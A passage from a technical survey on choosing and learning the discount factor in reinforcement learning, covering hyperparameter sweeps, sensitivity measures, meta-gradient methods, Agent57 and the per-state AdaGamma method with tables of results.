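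*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of shortening can make it impossible to identify the best policy, and distinguishes three ways this can happen. To see how information can be lost, suppose two recorded actions lead to the same rewards for 50 steps, after which one leads to a large reward and the other to nothing. An agent that learns only from separate 50-step pieces cannot tell the actions apart, however many pieces it has. Adding a value estimate at the end of each piece restores the difference only if the estimate is accurate, and learning an accurate estimate requires the bootstrapping that the shortening was meant to avoid.

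## Sensitivity to the discount factor and methods that learn it

The best guidance discount depends on the amount of data, the network, the noise in the returns and the scoring rule, and there is no practical formula for calculating it from these factors. Designers therefore either keep a familiar value such as 0.99 or run a *sweep*, training agents with several values and comparing their scores. Some algorithms instead adjust γ during training.

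### What a sweep can show

*AdaGamma* includes a sweep for two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, on simulated robots. These are average scores over five runs:

| γ | SAC, Humanoid | SAC, Ant | PPO, Humanoid | PPO, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 724 | 1,223 | 305 | 750 |
| 0.95 | 3,280 | 3,237 | 349 | 823 |
| 0.97 | 6,185 | 3,602 | 315 | 893 |
| 0.98 | 6,346 | 3,761 | 356 | 995 |
| 0.99 | 5,371 | 3,101 | 412 | 990 |
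| 0.999 | 5,576 | 918 | 448 | 1,034 |

SAC does best at γ = 0.98 on both robots and PPO at 0.999, so changing the algorithm moves the best effective horizon from 50 steps to 1,000. The robots and their rewards stay the same, so the difference has to come from how the algorithms learn. One likely reason is that SAC builds each target from a single reward and its own next estimate, which lets errors accumulate at a high γ, while PPO uses longer stretches of observed rewards. SAC's runs on Ant varied so much for γ between 0.95 and 0.98 that the ranking of those values is unreliable, but the collapse at 0.999 was consistent.

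A large effect of γ on the score doesn't imply that a designer has to tune it separately for every task. Adkins, Bowling and White proposed a measure in 2024 that separates the two. Let p(e, h) be an algorithm's normalized score in environment e with settings h, and let |E| be the number of environments. The sensitivity of the algorithm is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h p(e,h)\;-\;\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_e p(e,h)$$

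The left-hand term is the average score when the designer tunes the settings separately for each environment, and the right-hand term is the average score when the designer uses the best single choice of settings for all of them. Suppose γ = 0.9 scores 1 on one task and 0.4 on another, while γ = 0.99 scores 0.5 and 1 on the same tasks. Separate tuning gives an average of 1 and the best shared value gives 0.75, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.25.

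In the sweep above, SAC's score on Humanoid varies almost ninefold with γ, but its sensitivity to γ by this measure is zero, because 0.98 is the best of the six values on both robots. PPO's sensitivity is also zero, because 0.999 is best on both. Two walking robots are a very small sample, though. In a study published in 2021, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They listed γ among the most important settings and advised designers to tune it for each environment, starting from 0.99.

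Adkins and colleagues also count how many settings a designer has to tune per environment to get close to the fully tuned score. For example, if tuning γ and the learning rate is enough, the other settings can keep the same defaults in every environment.

### A chain of nine states

Hessel and colleagues tested a range of discount factors (γ) on a small problem in which an agent starts in the middle of a row of nine states. Moving left gives a reward of −1, and moving right gives 2d/9, where d is the distance from the left end. The episode ends at either end of the row, with a bonus of 9 at the right. The agent was a simple actor-critic that stored its values in a table. The researchers measured its average reward per step after 5,000 steps, with 20 runs per setting. Average reward was highest with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 and fell at lower and higher values.

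The poor results at low γ must come from the learning rather than from myopia, because moving right gives a higher immediate reward in every state and so is the best action even at γ = 0. For instance, a low γ removes most of the final bonus from the returns, which makes the policy updates smaller at a fixed learning rate.

When γ is high, part of the problem is the objective. One state before the right end, finishing gives a reward of 14/9 + 9 ≈ 10.6. The agent could first step back for a reward of −1 and return for a reward of 12/9 ≈ 1.3, and the 10.6 would still be available. Without discounting, each detour gains about 0.3, so the best plan is never to finish. But that plan yields only about 0.17 per step, while going straight to the right end and starting again yields about 3.5. The detour stops being worthwhile once γ is below roughly 0.98. The agent did poorly even at γ = 0.95, where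 going straight to the right end is still the best plan, so a high γ must also have made learning harder.

### Tasks where 0.99 fails

*Playing optical tweezers with deep reinforcement learning* (Praeger, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that learned to drag a microscopic bead through water with a focused laser without hitting other beads. Its inputs were the part of the sample under the microscope and the direction and distance of the target. In simulation, γ = 0.86 gave the highest average reward over three runs, while 0.99 did very badly. Praeger and colleagues attribute this to the narrow field of view. With a long horizon, the agent has to predict rewards along a path that is still mostly outside its view, so the predictions vary more.

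An effective horizon of seven steps is enough here because the agent earns reward for every pixel of progress. In one run on the real apparatus, the bead took 146 steps to arrive. Over that many steps, γ = 0.86 discounts the 1,000-point arrival bonus to less than a millionth of a point. Removing the bonus made little difference in training, but without the reward for progress the network failed to learn the task.

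The low values that Théberge and colleagues found for tracing nerve pathways, mostly 0.5 to 0.85, are harder to interpret because their group had favoured higher values in earlier work. On one of the data sets, the steps in the newer study were a third as long. Shorter steps require a higher γ to cover the same distance, and 0.85 per old step corresponds to about 0.95 per new step. The difference in step length therefore makes the disagreement larger. The two studies also used different search methods and training lengths, so it is unclear why the best value changed.

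In other tasks, a discount factor of 0.99 is too low. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm while it runs. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of bits by testing candidates, and the agent chooses how many candidates to generate at each step, with the goal of minimizing the total number of tests. A good policy from earlier theoretical work takes about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 steps for 100 bits, so longer strings require a longer horizon.

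The table gives the average number of tests per bit for the best policy found by Double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates values less. For the last column, the researchers also shifted the rewards by a constant to encourage exploration.

| γ | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits | 300 bits, shifted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.61 | 6.71 | 7.72 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
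| 0.995 | 5.01 | 5.86 | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 4.93 | 5.51 | 5.88 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

With ordinary rewards, the agent used 2% more tests at 50 bits and 19% more at 300 bits with γ = 0.995 than with γ = 1. It beat the theoretical policy at all four sizes with γ = 1, but only at the smallest with γ = 0.99.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between a long horizon and stable learning. It appears in the comparison with shifted rewards, where γ = 0.99 gave the steadiest learning of all. With ordinary rewards, agents with a higher γ also learned good policies sooner, so raising γ did not show the trade-off.

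Raising γ did not fix PPO's poor performance. With rescaled rewards and 300 bits, its best policies needed 8.04 tests per bit at γ = 0.99, 7.84 at γ = 0.995 and 8.19 at γ = 1. The researchers attribute this to noise, because the variance of PPO's returns stayed near 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew steeply with episode length at γ = 1. They also tuned seven of PPO's settings automatically, which gave γ = 0.986. Learning became steadier, but at 100 bits the best policy needed 6.62 tests per bit, more than the 5.97 reached by the default settings with γ = 1.

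### Settings that move the best value

With the shifted rewards in the last column, the best γ is 0.99 instead of 1. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward shifts every value by a fixed amount, and this offset is 50 times larger at γ = 0.9998 than at 0.99. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the larger offset destabilized the network. But when they measured the network's gradients, these settled at a similar size for every γ from 0.99 upwards, so the offset is at most part of the explanation. The episodes also end, so their length limits how large the offset can get.

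Hessel and colleagues describe how changing one setting can force a designer to change several others. If an agent that repeats each action for four frames starts to act on every frame, with γ still at 0.99, its horizon and return both shrink. In a task that pays 1 per frame, the return falls from 400 to 100. In many algorithms the size of an update is proportional to the return, so a learning rate that worked before is now too low. Raising γ to 0.9975 restores both the horizon and the return, but information about a distant reward has to pass through four times as many decisions as before.

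Like the reward scale, γ affects the size of the returns, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply them by ten. On the nine-state chain with γ = 0.8, the ordinary agent got much worse when Hessel and colleagues multiplied all the rewards by a number far above or below 1. A sweep over γ with one learning rate is therefore partly a test of which γ suits that learning rate. One remedy is PopArt, which tracks the mean and standard deviation of the returns and learns normalized values. With PopArt, the agent did better across several orders of magnitude of reward scale.

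The best discount factor may also depend on how much the agent explores. In *Acceleration of Crystal Structure Relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov (2025) trained agents to move the atoms of a disturbed crystal back to a stable arrangement in as few steps as possible. With little exploration noise, the agents needed an average of 11 steps at γ = 0.9 and 14.5 at γ = 0.9999. With constant, strong noise, they needed 30 steps at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.9999. A second algorithm showed a similar pattern. Trukhan and colleagues think that a high γ stabilizes the policy when immediate feedback is noisy, which is the reverse of the usual argument that a long horizon adds noise. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and each setting had only three to five runs.

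These interactions make it risky to compare algorithms at a shared γ. In the robot sweep, for example, fixing γ at 0.999 would make PPO look better than SAC on Ant, although SAC's best score on that task is more than three times PPO's.

### Learning γ by gradient

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) proposed that the agent adjust γ while it learns. An ordinary update depends on γ, so the agent can calculate how a slightly different γ would have changed the updated policy, then use new experience to estimate whether that change would have improved it. The *meta-gradient* is the derivative of the updated policy's estimated performance with respect to γ. For a simple policy-gradient agent with parameters θ, the calculation has four steps.

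1. *Inner update.* The agent collects some experience, calculates the return G with the current γ and updates its policy:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\big(G_t(\gamma)-v(S_t)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t|S_t)$$

2. *Effect of γ on the update.* Treating the old parameters and value estimates as fixed, the only part that depends on γ is the return:

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}=\alpha\,\frac{dG_t}{d\gamma}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t|S_t),\qquad \frac{dG_t}{d\gamma}=\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\gamma^{k-1}R_{t+k+1}$$

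3. *Outer objective.* The agent collects new experience and scores the updated policy by an objective J, which has its own discount factor. The gradient of J shows which changes to θ′ would improve that score.

4. *Chain rule.* Multiplying the two gives the effect of γ on the score, and the agent moves γ a small distance in that direction, with a meta step size β:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma+\beta\,\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta'}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}$$

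For example, an agent with γ = 0.8 waits for a reward of 2 three steps ahead. The return is 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02, but the agent expected 1.2, so the inner update makes waiting less likely. In the new experience the agent waits again. The outer objective doesn't discount, so the return is now the full 2. The agent expected an undiscounted return of only 1.5, so the outer gradient is towards making waiting more likely. A higher γ would have raised the return in the inner update and reduced the probability of waiting by less, so the product in step 4 is positive and γ goes up. If waiting had returned less than expected the second time, γ would have gone down.

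The same calculation works for other settings that affect the return. Xu and colleagues also used it for λ, which controls how much the return relies on value estimates. Their method improved results on Atari, but they still had to tune the outer discount by hand. Hessel and colleagues set the outer discount to 1, the discount used to evaluate agents on these games, to see whether the method could replace tuning altogether.

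On the nine-state chain, the researchers started γ at 0.95, a poor value for that task. The agent lowered it and matched the best fixed setting.

### Learned discounts on Atari and on robots

Hessel and colleagues then trained agents on 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game. They compared otherwise identical agents that used a fixed discount tuned for Atari in earlier work, a learned discount, or no discount. The undiscounted agent did very poorly overall. The other two did much better, with the learned discount slightly ahead.

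This supports Machado and colleagues' claim about discounted training, at least for this agent. However, the researchers chose the learning rate and other shared settings using an ordinary version of the agent, so these may suit discounted returns better. The undiscounted agent also did well on a few games, and in Bowling it scored higher than Rainbow and Ape-X, two of the strongest agents of the time.

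The learned horizons differed greatly between games. In Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham they rose to almost 1,000 decisions or more, while in Surround and Double Dunk they shrank during training. This suggests that no single γ suits all 57 games, yet the learned discount beat the fixed one only slightly. Either a wide range of values works well in many games, or the method doesn't always find a good one.

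Hessel and colleagues made four features of their agent adaptive, including the discount. The agent also learned how many times to repeat each action, normalized its returns with PopArt instead of clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, and used a network with memory instead of the standard processing of Atari images. To test whether these changes made the agent more general, they trained it on 28 control tasks without retuning it. It did much better than an agent with the usual Atari settings. On average, it also did better than an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although the tuned agent did better on a few of them.

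The experiment can't show how much of this is due to γ, because the two agents differed in all four features. But reward clipping can't have distorted the objective, since rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1.

### Choosing among several discounts

An agent can also try a fixed list of discount factors and keep using the ones that work. Agent57, which Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first agent to score above the human reference on all 57 Atari games. It learns 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on a bonus for exploring. At the start of each episode, a *bandit* algorithm picks which policy to use. It favours policies with high scores but gives some preference to those it has rarely tried, and it uses only recent results because the best choice changes as the agent learns.

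The bandit compares policies by their total undiscounted score in a whole game, so the evaluation discount directly affects the choice. The designer can therefore include extreme values of γ for the agent to use where they help. Badia and colleagues found that γ = 0.9999 allowed an earlier agent to beat the human reference in Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end, but made that agent unstable when they used it for every game. Agent57 is limited as evidence about γ because each choice also sets the exploration bonus and the agent needed a very large amount of experience.

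The policies in such a family can share one network and one stream of experience. A common design gives the network a separate output for each discount factor γ and trains each output on a target that uses its own γ. After training, a designer can let the agent act on each output in turn and keep the one with the best actual score. This requires extra test episodes but not a new training run for every γ. The method differs somewhat from a sweep because the outputs influence each other through the shared layers and one policy may have collected most of the data. The influence between outputs can be useful, as it was when Zhang and colleagues trained PPO's value network on many horizons at once.

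An agent can also learn only the differences between neighbouring horizons. Let W be the difference between a policy's value under a higher discount γ′ and its value under γ. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$W(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\gamma'-\gamma)\,V_\gamma(s')+\gamma'\,W(s')\big]$$

As in the expansion by Tang and colleagues, short-horizon values take the place of rewards. With a reward of 1 on every step, the values at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are 10 and 100. Their difference, W, is 90, which matches the right-hand side of the equation, 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90 = 90. Romoff and colleagues based a learning algorithm on this split in 2019. The short-horizon part can settle quickly while the longer-horizon parts are still changing.

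### A discount for each state

AdaGamma learns a separate discount for each state. A small network maps each state to γ(s), usually between 0.9 and 0.999, which replaces the constant γ in the value targets. As in White's tasks, the discounts along a trajectory multiply, so a single state with a low γ(s) reduces the weight of all later rewards.

This network is difficult to train well. The obvious method, reducing the squared bootstrapping error (r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s))², lets the network reduce the error by lowering γ(s), which makes the target depend less on the next state's value. In a test on a simulated navigation task, this method gave almost the same discount in every state, about 0.911. Without extra penalties, both this method and the version trained on held-out errors gave the lower limit of 0.9 everywhere.

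AdaGamma avoids this by comparing the one-step target with a return G that covers five observed rewards and uses a separate reference discount γ̄:

$$\text{loss}=\big(r+\gamma(s)\,V(s')-G^{(5)}_{\bar\gamma}\big)^2$$

Lowering γ(s) now helps only if the five-step return is lower too. Suppose r = 1, V(s′) = 100 and γ̄ = 0.98. If the rewards after s′ imply a value of only 95 for s′, the five-step return is 1 + 0.98 × 95 = 94.1, and the best γ(s) is 0.931. If they imply a value of 100, matching V(s′), the best γ(s) is 0.98, the same as the reference. So the learned discount differs from the reference mainly where the value estimates do not match the rewards that follow. On this reading, the learned discount corrects errors in the values, so it is part of the learner even though it varies with the state.

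The table compares AdaGamma with the usual constant, the best constant the researchers tried, and a simpler rule that lowers γ(s) where two value estimates disagree.

| Algorithm and task | γ = 0.99 | Best constant γ | Disagreement rule | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, navigation | 27.8 | 28.0 (0.98) | 27.5 | 28.3 |
| SAC, Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 (0.98) | 6,606 | 6,908 |
| SAC, Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 (0.975) | 3,621 | 4,130 |
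| PPO, navigation | 22.6 | 25.7 (0.999) | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 412 | 456 (0.995) | 434 | 477 |
| PPO, Ant | 990 | 1,065 (0.998) | 1,019 | 1,172 |

AdaGamma has the highest score in every row, but with SAC on the two robots, a better constant γ would have achieved about two-thirds of the gain over 0.99. The remaining advantage on Humanoid, about 9%, is much larger than the variation between runs, while the advantage on Ant is well within that variation. *AdaGamma* attributes the improvement to state-dependent discounting rather than a better overall γ, and the Humanoid result is the best evidence for this explanation.

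The navigation task also counts unsafe behaviour as a cost, with a limit of 25. With SAC, AdaGamma lowered the average cost from 53 to 29, a larger improvement than in reward, though costs varied widely between runs.

The researchers also tested AdaGamma for four weeks on about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. SAC with AdaGamma chose the coupons for half of the users, and standard SAC chose them for the other half. The AdaGamma group placed more additional orders per user in all four weeks, and total discounts were nearly the same in both groups. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but the trial had no group with a retuned constant γ, so it can't show whether the benefit came from varying γ between states.

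### The settings that remain

One objection is that these methods only replace the choice of γ with choices about how to learn it. A designer who uses meta-gradients has to choose an outer discount, a meta step size and the amount of experience in each outer update.

The outer discount is the easiest of these outer settings to justify, because it can equal the evaluation discount. Hessel and colleagues set it that way and used the same meta step size, 0.001, on all 57 games and 28 control tasks. This is some evidence that the outer settings need less tuning than γ.

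The length of the outer experience is a more serious problem. Hessel and colleagues used 150 steps for each ordinary update but only 15 for each update of γ. If the outer return stops after those 15 steps, later rewards have no influence on γ. If it ends with a value estimate instead, that estimate was learned with the same γ that the outer objective is supposed to evaluate, and a low γ leaves out most of what comes later. A separate undiscounted estimate would remove this bias, but it would be as hard to learn as the undiscounted values that discounting was meant to avoid. Even so, γ rose high enough on some games to give horizons of almost 1,000 decisions, much longer than the outer experience.

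Meta-gradient methods also evaluate γ by the effect of one update. A low γ may improve the next update by reducing noise but still lead to a worse policy after a million updates. A bandit that compares whole games has less of this problem, but it can only choose from the γ values the designer listed, and it needs many episodes to distinguish similar ones.

AdaGamma leaves the designer with more choices, and some of them matter a lot. Using ten rewards in the comparison return instead of five raised SAC's average cost on the navigation task back to 56. With 20 rewards, PPO's score fell from 26.3 to 16.1. The reference discount also matters. It normally drifts towards the average learned discount, which ended at 0.9989 on the navigation task, close to the upper limit of 0.999. In shorter runs with a fixed reference, the average was 0.971. On Ant, where the listed range was 0.97 to 0.999, SAC's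 average ended at 0.9733, near the lower limit. In both tasks, the allowed range may have influenced the horizon as much as the learning did.

In the robot sweep, trying six constant values of γ with five runs each took 30 runs per algorithm and task. A method that learns γ saves work only if its own settings don't need a similar search. That depends on how well one choice of those settings works across many tasks, which the measure from Adkins and colleagues could quantify.
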